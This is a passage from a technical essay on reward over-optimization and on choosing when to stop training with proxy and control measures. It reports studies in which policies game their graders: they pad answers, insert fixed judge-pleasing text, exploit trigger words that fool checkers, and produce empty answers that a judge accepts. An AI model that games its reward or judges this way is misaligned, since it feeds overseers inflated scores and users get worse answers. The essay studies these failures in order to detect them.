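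If a policy's average score is higher than the score of almost every answer in the comparison data, the policy is producing answers of a kind the reward model has rarely seen. Extremal Goodhart can occur on such answers. An engineer can't tell from the score whether they are bad. In this case, the researchers found out by reading them.

### Control scores in molecule design

Chemists have debated what a gap between two proxies means in computer-aided drug design. A search program proposes new molecules, and a classifier trained on laboratory results predicts the probability that each one is active against a disease-related protein. The program then changes its proposals to raise that probability, which is the training proxy.

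Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, added two control scores to this procedure. They divided each of three public data sets into halves and trained three classifiers:

- The optimization classifier learned from the first half, and the search program tried to raise its score.
- The model control learned from the same half but with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training.
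- The data control learned from the second half.

If the optimization score is high but the model control score is low, this suggests a quirk of one classifier. If only the data control score is low, the quirk probably comes from the first half of the data. In experiments with three search programs, the optimization score kept rising while both control scores lagged far behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the programs were exploiting quirks of the optimization classifier and its data. They recommended ending the search once the control scores stop rising, which is early stopping with a second proxy.

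In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) reproduced the divergence but disputed the explanation. Renz and colleagues had assumed that without exploitation, a molecule with a high optimization score would also have a high control score. To test this, Langevin and colleagues set aside 10% of each data set before training any classifier, then added chemically similar variants of those molecules. They didn't need to know whether the variants were active, because they were only comparing the classifiers with one another.

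The classifiers already disagreed about these molecules, which no program had optimized. Among those with the highest optimization scores, the data control score differed from the optimization score by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the data set for EGFR, a protein involved in some cancers, the highest optimization scores were between 0.5 and 0.6, but the same molecules had data control scores below 0.2. A search program that stayed among ordinary molecules, without exploiting any classifier, would therefore probably not raise the data control score much above 0.2.

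This is the drop from 3 to 2 in the example with normal distributions. Selecting for a high value of one score leads to a lower value of the other, even if the search program has done nothing unusual. Langevin and colleagues used the set-aside molecules to calculate how large a drop to expect. For each optimization score the program reached, they took the control scores of set-aside molecules with similar optimization scores and computed a range that should contain 95% of control scores. The observed control scores did not fall below this range.

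An engineer optimizing a language model could calculate the same baseline before training, using two reward models and a large set of answers from the starting policy, but no human grades. Selection alone would produce a gap between the two models' scores as large as the one among starting-policy answers with the same training score, so only a larger gap is evidence that optimization has made the disagreement worse. However, the baseline can't cover training scores that no starting-policy answer reaches, and late in training most answers may score that high.

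The test on molecules was also fairly weak. The three data sets contained only 842, 667 and 842 molecules, of which 40, 140 and 59 were active. The classifiers were therefore unreliable, and many outcomes would have been compatible with their disagreement. Langevin and colleagues say that their result doesn't rule out exploitation.

They also tried two tasks in which the classifiers agreed from the start. In one, they paired similar molecules and put one of each pair in each half of the data. In the other, they kept one of the original data sets but changed the classifiers. Each classifier was a random forest, a group of decision trees whose score is the share of trees that predict activity. They doubled the number of trees to 200 and required each tree to base every prediction on at least three training molecules instead of one. The higher minimum makes it harder for a tree to fit chance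 patterns in the data.

In both tasks, the control scores stayed close to the optimization score throughout. Langevin and colleagues also started the search programs from the set-aside molecules, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a large chemical database. This change may account for some of the improvement, because it kept the search closer to the kind of molecules the classifiers had learned from.

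The two papers disagree about whether the search program or the classifiers cause the gap between the optimized score and the control scores, but watching the control scores is good advice either way. If two equally good classifiers score a molecule differently, the one whose score the search program was optimizing is less trustworthy. If the gap existed before optimization, as Langevin and colleagues argue in their reply, stopping earlier won't remove it, and the engineer needs better data or a classifier that fits fewer chance patterns in the data.

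Good control scores still didn't guarantee useful molecules. In both tasks where all the classifiers agreed, one of the search programs produced structures that no chemist would consider as drugs, with long chains of sulphur bonds and repeats of the same nitrogen-rich ring. The classifiers had learned only to predict activity against one protein, so their scores didn't reflect whether a molecule was stable or could be made.

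## Experiments that set proxy scores beside a better measure

Engineers can compare two proxies with each other at any time, as Anthropic's researchers did with reward models trained on two halves of their data. But this comparison doesn't locate the turnover, the point where true quality starts to fall. To find it, experimenters need a better measure to stand in for the true objective. They have used a large reward model, panels of language models, answer keys and human reviewers' decisions, all of which have errors too.

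### A reward model in the role of the truth

Gao and colleagues replaced expensive human grades with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. It came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences. The proxy reward models had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues labelled the proxies' training data by always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. Any disagreement with the gold model is therefore the proxy's error by definition.

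Their measure of optimization effort rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The logarithm compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to an answer $y$, and the sum averages this comparison over the optimized policy's answers. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the optimized policy always gives one particular answer that the starting policy gave 1% of the time, the divergence is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$.

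For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows from $n$ alone if ties between candidates are negligibly rare. The selected answer's proxy rank $u$ has the density $nu^{n-1}$, compared with 1 under the starting policy, so the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the second integral equals $-1/n$. This gives 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and 10.0 for 60,000. The distance $d$, its square root, grows only from 2.4 to 3.2.

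With both methods of optimization, the gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the fitted gold curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ has the slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$. It therefore peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. (One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the peak score, but that is the peak's position.)

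If this peak is at $d = 2$, an engineer reaches it with about 150 candidates per prompt, but needs about 1,400 to go 25% farther and about 24 million to reach $d = 4$, where the gain has fallen to zero. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The distance $d$ therefore grows roughly in proportion to the steps, and an engineer can overshoot the peak just by letting a run continue.

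The fitted curve for reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every size of proxy, while $\beta$ shrank as the proxies grew. If $\beta$ falls enough to raise $\alpha/\beta$ from 2 to 3, the peak moves from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 7.4$. The formula can't be right at the start of a run, where its slope is infinite.

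More training comparisons also made a proxy more robust, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point, did not raise the gold score at any given distance. It only made the run settle at a shorter distance, which they compare to early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The engineer still has to choose the strength of the penalty, and the proxy score doesn't show which strength ends the run near the peak gold score.

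The best-of-n results also rule out overfitting to the prompts as the cause of the decline in the better measure. Best-of-n changes no weights, so the policy can't memorize prompts, and every prompt is effectively held out. The average proxy score on new prompts would have kept rising throughout the decline.

Later work has qualified two parts of this account. Wahi cites a proof by Beirami and colleagues that $\log n - (n-1)/n$ is only an upper bound on the divergence. If a policy has two equally likely answers, the best of 10 candidates is almost always the higher-scoring one, and the divergence is 0.69, about half the 1.40 that the formula gives. The difference should be small for long answers, which seldom repeat word for word. Khalaf and colleagues also showed that quality need not rise and then fall.

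An example from Gao and colleagues shows that the gold model also makes mistakes. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates, a small proxy selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it selected an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. This doesn't affect the experiment's internal logic, because the gold model defines what is good there. But a policy that people actually use could get worse before its gold score falls.

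### One training run measured in four ways

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, applied several measures to the same training runs, so their rubric experiment shows how the apparent turnover depends on the measure. It covered scientific questions as well as medical ones. The verifier, the language model that scored answers during training, decided which of a rubric's criteria each answer met. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the verifier accepts the criterion and 0 when it doesn't, the training score was

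$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained against a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and separately against a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Both verifiers were compared with the majority verdict of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its scientific ones, the weak verifier accepted a criterion that the panel rejected. The strong verifier did so in 4.8% and 5.5%. Every 25 steps, the training verifier and the panel used the same rubrics to score the policy's answers to 300 held-out questions in each subject.

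On these held-out questions, the training verifier's score was highest at the last or second-to-last checkpoint in all four runs, so early stopping on this score would have meant training to the end or close to it. With the weak verifier, the panel's score peaked around the middle of training, at step 250 of 475 in the medical run.

Overshooting did little harm to the panel score, however. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. For all three sizes, an engineer who chose the checkpoint with the best training score would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of the peak panel score. The largest policy's panel score was still at its highest at the last checkpoint. The weak verifier mostly produced training-score gains that the panel score didn't reflect, rather than a steep decline in the panel score.

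With the weak verifier, the share of false progress grew during training. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the verifier had newly accepted since the previous one and calculated what share of their weight all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in the medical run and from 63% to 75% in the scientific run. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

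They also sorted all 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35% the verifier gave credit for something the answer had left unsaid, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that an answer written to exploit one verifier has a fair chance of fooling the other, though similar proportions don't prove that the two err on the same answers.

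As an outside check, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies every 50 steps on 1,000 examples from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the responses. In the run with the weak verifier, the score rose to 0.2925 at step 200 and fell to 0.2773 by step 450, which erased 25% of the gain. In the run with the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at the end.

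The drop after step 200 is only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the peak is the highest of ten noisy measurements, so luck probably inflated the peak a little. If the change in score per example had a standard deviation of 0.3, the drop would have a standard error of about one point, which would make it weak evidence of a decline on its own. The panel's score supports a decline, because it peaked within 50 steps of the HealthBench score's peak in the same run. But Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per setting, so they can't say how much the peak would move in a repeat.

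Finally, the panel models compared the last checkpoint with the starting model. In the medical run with the strong verifier, they preferred the trained policy when they judged with the rubrics and the starting model when they judged without them. Without the rubrics, they rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness on a scale from 1 to 7, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

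The four measures give different accounts of the medical runs:

| Measure | What it has in common with the training score | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training verifier, held-out questions | Verifier and rubrics | Rises to the end | Rises to the end |
| Panel with the rubrics | Rubrics | Peaks at step 250, then declines slightly | Rises until near the end |
| HealthBench | The use of rubrics | Peaks at step 200, then loses a quarter of its gain | Rises to step 350, then stays nearly level |
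| Panel without the rubrics | The use of language model judges | Final overall quality 2.3 points below the start | Final overall quality about 1 point below the start |

The run with the strong verifier improved on every measure that uses a rubric, but judges without rubrics found that quality declined. These judges compared only the beginning and end of the run, so their verdict doesn't show when the decline began. Quality may have risen for 100 steps and then fallen, or it may have fallen from the start.

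### Whether HealthBench shares the bias

An engineer who relied on HealthBench scores would have stopped the weak verifier's run at step 200 and the strong verifier's run almost at the end. How good those stopping points are depends on how much of the training rubrics' bias HealthBench shares.

To describe that bias, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the training rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a list, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether a statement is true or whether the answer avoids something undesirable carried 8.6%. Between the start and end of training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, and from 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%.

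Someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every false or irrelevant statement a bad answer might add. A policy can therefore raise its score by writing more. In the medical runs, answers became 2.8 times as long with the strong verifier and 4.1 times as long with the weak one.

HealthBench has different questions, a different grader and different writers from the training rubrics. But 76.1% of its weight still rewards the presence of something, and only 22.5% rewards correctness or restraint, so it probably shares part of their bias. When judges compared answers to HealthBench's own questions, those with rubrics and those without disagreed in the same way as before.

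A measure that repeats part of the training score's error peaks later than true quality does. If HealthBench repeated half of the error, and the curves had the shape of the worked example with $V = 10t - t^2$, true quality in the weak verifier's run would have peaked at step 100 instead of step 200. Nobody has measured how much of the error HealthBench repeats, but its peak is better treated as the latest plausible stopping point than as the best one.

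The judges without rubrics may err in the other direction. They were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That preference is sensible in medicine, but it penalizes the change that rubric training produces. A reader who prefers a complete answer with a few mistakes might see a smaller decline, or none.

The panel is also less authoritative than its role suggests. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with those of medical experts on about 3,200 criteria. They averaged how well a model identified passes and how well it identified failures, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. The panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong verifier 80.2 and the weak verifier 76.3. The panel models were therefore about as accurate as the strong verifier, and the panel may be wrong where the two disagree.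 There is more reason to trust the panel over the weak verifier, though its models scored only about four points higher. The experts judged answers from older GPT-4 models, so these scores don't show how accurate the panel is on answers from a policy that has been optimized.

### Legal questions with an answer key

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. These questions have an answer key, so no judge is needed to score them. The researchers deliberately left the answer out of their proxy, which rewarded citations, legal jargon and length.

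They also designed a warning signal, the Confidence Theater Score, to detect answers that merely look lawyerly. It uses the same three features in a different formula and depends almost entirely on length. They measured it and the accuracy on 84 held-out questions at three early checkpoints, and took the proxy score from the training batches:

| Step | Proxy score | Confidence Theater Score, held-out | Accuracy, held-out |
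|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.890 | 0.500 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.916 | 0.440 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.937 | 0.333 |

The Confidence Theater Score is a second proxy here, measured on held-out questions, and it rose as accuracy fell. An engineer who took a higher score to mean better answers would have kept training. The intended reading would have alerted the engineer to a problem, but only because Sahoo and Shenk already knew which features the policy would exploit. By the end of training, nearly all answers scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer separated good answers from bad ones.

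Correct answers fell from 42 to 28. This drop is about 2.2 standard errors if one treats the two checkpoints as separate samples, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, but the estimate is imprecise. Over the complete run of 476 steps, accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, which leaves less doubt about the decline.

The policy may not have become worse at law. Answers were limited to 256 tokens and were supposed to end with "Yes" or "No." Because the proxy rewarded length, the answers grew until they filled the limit, and the share that included a verdict fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Among the roughly 35 that still had one, 65.7% were correct, compared with 55.6% before training. Sahoo and Shenk say that a test with a higher length limit would show whether the policy had learned to avoid a verdict or just reached the limit before giving one.

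Even with an answer key, the result depends on how one scores a missing answer. Accuracy counts it as a wrong answer. During training, Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a score that gave +1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 questions, this score would have fallen only slightly, from about 0.10 to 0.03, while accuracy collapsed. The decline would have been small because the starting model's many wrong verdicts nearly cancelled its correct ones. Which measure is closer to the true objective depends on whether a client is better off with a wrong answer or with no answer.

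### Rewriting prompts to please a judge

Over-optimization can happen without changing a model's weights. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes contract-review systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions, keeping the versions that score well. Human reviewers had decided whether each clause broke a company rule, marked the relevant text and written down their reasons. A judge model then compared the system's explanation with the reviewer's.

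The rewrite that more than tripled the judge's pass rate instructed the system to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of the judge's preferred terms. The system's precision in identifying defects, the better measure here, stayed the same despite the large gain on the proxy. The result is therefore not an example of turnover, where the better measure starts to fall as the proxy keeps rising.

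The number of cases must have been small, because this kind of failure appeared in compliance tests, none of which had more than 19 cases. If the pass rates of 23.1% before the rewrite and 80.0% after it come from a single test, the first must be 3 of 13, and the second could be 4 of 5, 8 of 10 or 12 of 15. The rise is still too large to be luck in most of these combinations, but its exact size means little.

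Testing on new contracts would not have exposed the trick, because the fixed passage was part of the instructions. The system would have added it to explanations of new clauses too, and the same judge would have rewarded it.

This also affects the result Wahi considers his best evidence of real improvement. In the largest test, he kept 19 of the 100 cases out of the optimization. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the other 81 cases and by 10.5 points on the 19. The nearly equal gains are evidence that the optimization did not just memorize cases. But the gain on the held-out cases is two cases, and rerunning the test without any changes can move a result by one. A language model judge also graded both sets, so we would expect equal gains from either better work or a closer match to the judge's preferences.

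Faults in the software around a judge can also carry over to new data. In an early prototype, Wahi's team optimized the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, to make its ratings match reference ratings. The optimizer replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving ratings, and the software recorded a 3 for each missing one. Since most reference ratings were near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder. The placeholder would also have had the lower error on any held-out set with a similar spread of ratings.

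### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In mathematics and programming, experimenters can often compare a flawed automatic check with a correct one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such checks and conclude that the harm depends less on how often a check is wrong than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

The clearest evidence is a controlled experiment in which Egashira and colleagues altered a correct checker for arithmetic tasks so that it also accepted wrong answers containing a trigger word. With "python" as the trigger, the final policy solved 0.6% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with 85.6% under the correct checker. With the opening word "Certainly", it stalled at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. The damage grew with the advantage a trigger gave and with how often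 the policy produced it before training, which matches the formula for the ideal reinforcement learning policy.

A held-out score from the altered checker would have been very high throughout, because the trigger word works on any task. Some other checker errors stay harmless. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, programming tests that let some wrong programs pass raised the training score by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out tasks barely changed. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, so the error added a nearly constant bias to the score.

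Chance also affects whether a policy finds an error. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a judge model marked answers to mathematical problems right or wrong. Five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly into policies that gave empty answers, which the judge accepted. The rubric and legal experiments had only one run per setting, which is a reason for caution about their results. Both also used Qwen models, as did 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, so it isn't clear how far the results extend to other models.

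### When the gold judge is fooled as well

A gold judge that stands in for human preference can overrate an answer, unlike the gold model in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, whose scores define which answers are good. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained policies against judges that reasoned before giving a verdict and judges that did not, then checked the results with a separate gold judge.

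Policies trained with judges that did not reason learned to exploit them, whatever the judges' size. Policies trained with reasoning judges received high scores from the gold judge, but they had learned to write answers that fooled it too. They also reached a win rate of 89.6% in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model.

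If the experimenters had looked only at the gold judge's scores, they would have concluded that reasoning judges solve the problem. The policies had never optimized those scores, so the gold judge was held out in the usual sense, and the benchmark added new tasks. But the policies exploited an error that all these judges shared.

A fall in a gold judge's score is therefore more informative than a rise. If optimization makes the gold judge overrate the answers more and more, a fall in its score means true quality has fallen by at least as much. A rise may mean that the answers are better, or that the gold judge is overrating them as the proxy does.

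## What makes a measure independent enough to stop on

A measure is independent enough to stop on if its error doesn't grow along with the training proxy's error as optimization proceeds. At optimization effort $t$, the measure's score is

$$M(t) = V(t) + E(t),$$

where $V$ is true quality and $E$ is the measure's average error on the answers the policy gives at that point. A constant $E$ does no harm, but if $E$ rises, $M$ peaks too late or never, and if $E$ falls, $M$ peaks too early.

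Whether a measure is independent enough of the proxy depends on the training run as well as on the measure. Suppose the proxy and the measure are judges from competing companies, and both overrate long answers. Despite its different source, the measure isn't independent enough if the policy's answers are getting longer, but it might be if optimization doesn't change their length.

An engineer can check a candidate measure against trusted measurements at an early and a late checkpoint. Suppose all scores are win rates, the percentage of prompts on which a grader prefers the policy's answer to the starting policy's.

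| Measure | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful experts | 60% | 55% | none (the standard) |
| Training proxy | 65% | 80% | 20 points |
| Candidate measure | 62% | 64% | 7 points |

The candidate repeats 7 of the 20 points, or 35%. With the quadratic curves from the earlier worked example, stopping at this candidate's peak would keep 71% of the possible gain.

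### Candidate measures

| Candidate | Shared bias it removes | Shared bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Same scorer, new random seed | Quirks from random choices in training | Raters' tastes, the data sample, the pretrained model, the written criteria |
| Scorer trained on other comparisons | Quirks of one data sample | Raters' tastes, the pretrained model, the written criteria |
| Judge from another model family | Leanings of one pretrained model | Leanings common to models trained on similar text, the written criteria |
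| A different question, such as overall quality instead of a rubric | The rubric's omissions and loopholes | The judge's own tastes |
| Blinded expert review | Errors peculiar to models, and reviewers' expectations about newer versions | Reviewers' liking for the optimized style |
| An observed outcome | Errors of judgement | Any gap between the outcome and what people want |

Changing the random seed makes a reward model more independent if the seed changes in pretraining, not just in reward-model training. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each, also with different seeds. All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on validation data. When one of them picked the best of several answers, reward models built on the same pretrained model overrated the chosen answers, while those built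 on the other four gave them clearly lower scores. Using larger models did not close this gap.

Anthropic trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data, but both started from models with the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore think the gap between their scores may understate how far the policy was exploiting its reward model. Using different pretraining seeds didn't remove every shared error either. Even when the score combined reward models from all five pretrained models, policies optimized for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those optimized for summary quality wrote ones that were too long.

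Language model judges show a similar pattern. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in seed, and their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. On one benchmark, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.94 within juries made up of a single Qwen3 model. By the formula for correlated judges, any number of votes from such a jury is equivalent to fewer than 1.1 independent votes.

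Switching to another model family does not reliably make errors independent. Hossain and colleagues predicted before collecting data that errors would be more strongly correlated within a family than across families. This held in one data set, but family did not explain the shared errors in general. *When the Judge Changes* likewise finds that mixing families under the same prompt doesn't make the errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. About half of these unanimous mistakes were toward the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of the items.

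A stronger judge may be a better choice than a merely different one. In *When the Judge Changes*, a measure of bias toward padded answers was 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax. Even the stronger judges were still biased, though.

A correlation between two judges' errors on a fixed set of answers is a warning sign, but it doesn't establish whether the judges are independent enough. They can make the same mistakes on difficult questions and still be useful for stopping if optimization doesn't make those mistakes more common. But if both overrate flattery, the correlation will barely reflect it when few of the answers are flattering, even though optimization could produce many more of them.

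Changing the question judges are asked removes a different kind of bias. When models judged the medical answers without a rubric, they found the decline that the same models had missed when using one.

In blinded expert review, experts see answers in random order without knowing which checkpoint produced them, but they can still see each answer's style. If the policy has learned to sound confident, experts may find its mistakes harder to notice, and their error then grows with the training proxy's error. An engineer can test for this by planting the same kinds of factual error in answers from an early and a late checkpoint. If experts catch 80% of the planted errors in the early answers and 60% in the late ones, the new style is misleading them. Asking experts to check individual claims against sources before giving an overall verdict should reduce the effect.

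An observed outcome doesn't depend on anyone's impression of an answer. For a program, it might be whether users reported a fault in the following month. Outcomes arrive slowly and have many causes besides the quality of the answer, so a change in quality is hard to detect. Some outcomes are also close to what the training rewarded, such as user approval in A/B tests, which rose with the flattering GPT-4o update.

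### How many comparisons an engineer needs

Expert review is expensive because small changes in quality require large samples. Suppose the true win rate falls from $p_1 = 60\%$ at one checkpoint to $p_2 = 55\%$ at a later one. The engineer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The standard formula for the number of comparisons at each checkpoint is

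$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4875}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}530.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If an expert needs ten minutes for each comparison, evaluating one checkpoint takes about 255 hours. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take about 385 comparisons per checkpoint, but detecting a fall to 58% would take about 9,500.

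Testing the two checkpoints against each other takes fewer comparisons. Win rates of 60% and 55% against the starting policy correspond to odds of 1.5 and 1.22. If odds multiply, as they do in the model behind Elo ratings, experts will prefer the earlier checkpoint to the later one with odds of about 1.23, or 55.1% of the time. Distinguishing 55.1% from an even split takes about 750 comparisons, a quarter of the 3,060 needed to measure both checkpoints against the starting policy.

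An engineer who only has to choose a checkpoint doesn't need this much certainty. The better checkpoint has the higher measured win rate about 84% of the time with 200 comparisons at each checkpoint, and about 69% with 50.

A small sample of this kind can be more reliable than a very large biased one. Suppose the true win rate is 60% at the earlier checkpoint and 55% at the later one, but a language model judge overstates the first by 2 points and the second by 10. The measured rates are then 62% and 65%, so the engineer picks the worse checkpoint, and collecting a million comparisons makes that mistake more certain. Fifty expert comparisons per checkpoint would identify the better one more often than not.

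The judge would be the better guide if its overstatement grew by less than the 5 points by which quality fell. If it grew by 3 points, the judge's score would fall by 2, and a large enough sample would detect that reliably. To choose between the two measures, an engineer needs some trusted measurements to compare the growth in bias with the change in quality.

The engineer can also combine the judge's scores with expert grades. The judge scores many answers from each checkpoint, experts grade a random few of the same answers, and the engineer corrects the judge's average by the average difference between the two on the answers both graded. Because the engineer re-estimates the correction at every checkpoint, growing bias in the judge doesn't bias the corrected average. The number of expert grades needed depends on how closely the judge's scores track the experts' across answers. With a correlation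 of 0.7 and the best weighting of the judge's scores, the engineer needs about half as many expert grades as without the judge.

### Reusing the measure

Stopping on a measure applies much less optimization pressure to it than training on it does. Training makes thousands of small changes to the policy, each in a direction that raises the training proxy. Stopping only uses the measure to choose one of perhaps 20 checkpoints, and the policy gets no feedback from it. If the measure has a weakness that the training proxy lacks, training doesn't push the policy toward exploiting it.

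An experiment with a gold reward model could measure how much this matters. The experimenters would use the gold model to label two sets of comparisons, train a reward model on each, optimize a policy against one, and stop when the policy's score under the other peaks. They would then compare this policy's gold score with that of a policy optimized against both reward models together. This would show whether a limited supply of labels is more useful for training or for stopping.

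The advantage shrinks when a team uses the same measure to choose among many runs. Suppose 200 runs with different settings all have a true win rate of 55%, and experts make 200 comparisons for each. Through luck alone, the highest-scoring run will have a measured win rate of about 65%. New comparisons for that run would correct the overestimate. They would not help if the runs differed in how well they persuade the experts, because the team would have selected the most persuasive run, and it would persuade the same experts again.

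*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) examines how repeated use makes a held-out set less reliable, even when its labels are perfect. It lists checking a stopping condition among the common ways of reusing one. In its experiment, each example had 10,000 attributes and a label, all random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones kept attributes whose correlation with the label, in both sets, had the same sign and was larger than its typical chance size. The analyst then combined 500 of them into a classifier, whose measured accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%.

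The 63% comes from attributes that pass both checks by luck. About 5% of the attributes do, or roughly 500, and their correlation with the label in the held-out set averages about 0.015. The classifier adds them up, so the sum leans toward the correct label by $500 \times 0.015 \approx 7.6$, compared with a random spread of $\sqrt{500} \approx 22$. A normal variable with that mean and spread has the correct sign 63% of the time. If the analyst had built the classifier without looking at the held-out set, Hoeffding's inequality would have put the measured accuracy within 1.4 points of the true one with 95% confidence.

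Ordinary early stopping avoids this problem because the validation set doesn't influence the checkpoints. The problem returns when an engineer chooses the settings of the next run after seeing where the last one stopped. Dwork and colleagues bound the effect by counting what the engineer could have learned. Suppose there are 20 runs of 100 checkpoints each, and the engineer sees only where each run stopped. Before the last run there are $100^{19}$ possible histories, and each could lead to a different set of 100 checkpoints, so the union bound must cover about $100^{20}$ checkpoints instead of 2,000. With 10,000 validation examples and a 5% chance of failure, $\epsilon$ rises from 2.4 to 6.9 percentage points. This is a worst case, but it doesn't apply if the engineer also sees the scores.

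Their algorithm Thresholdout limits what the engineer learns about the held-out set. For each classifier the engineer submits, it compares accuracy on the training set with accuracy on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training accuracy, which reveals only that they are close. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out accuracy with some noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering altogether. The number of classifiers it can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them overfit. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, though the accuracy it reported could be off by up to 4 points.

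Thresholdout suits benchmarks with a fixed answer key. For expert review of a policy's answers, it is simpler to use new prompts for each checkpoint, which adds no work because experts have to grade every checkpoint's answers anyway. Neither method corrects systematic errors in the labels or the reviewers' judgments. A team can limit their damage by using one measure to decide when to stop and another to judge the final policy, just as supervised learning separates the validation set from the test set.

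### Stopping rules without a true measurement

Some stopping rules don't require measuring the true objective during the run. The proxy's scores alone can't show when the true objective starts to get worse, so each of these rules has to rely on an assumption instead.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) assumes a limit on how much the proxy and the true objective differ. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies form a list of numbers, $\eta$. A reward function is a list of the same length, and the policy's total reward is the sum of each frequency times the matching reward. The proxy and the true objective are two directions in the same space, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree, with an angle of zero meaning that they rank all policies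 alike.

Suppose the angle is at most $\theta$, and the next training step moves the policy at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the step is at an angle $\varphi + \theta$ to the true objective. It lowers true reward if this exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. Since the proxy rises at a rate proportional to $\cos\varphi$, the engineer can observe when this point arrives. The rule is to stop as soon as

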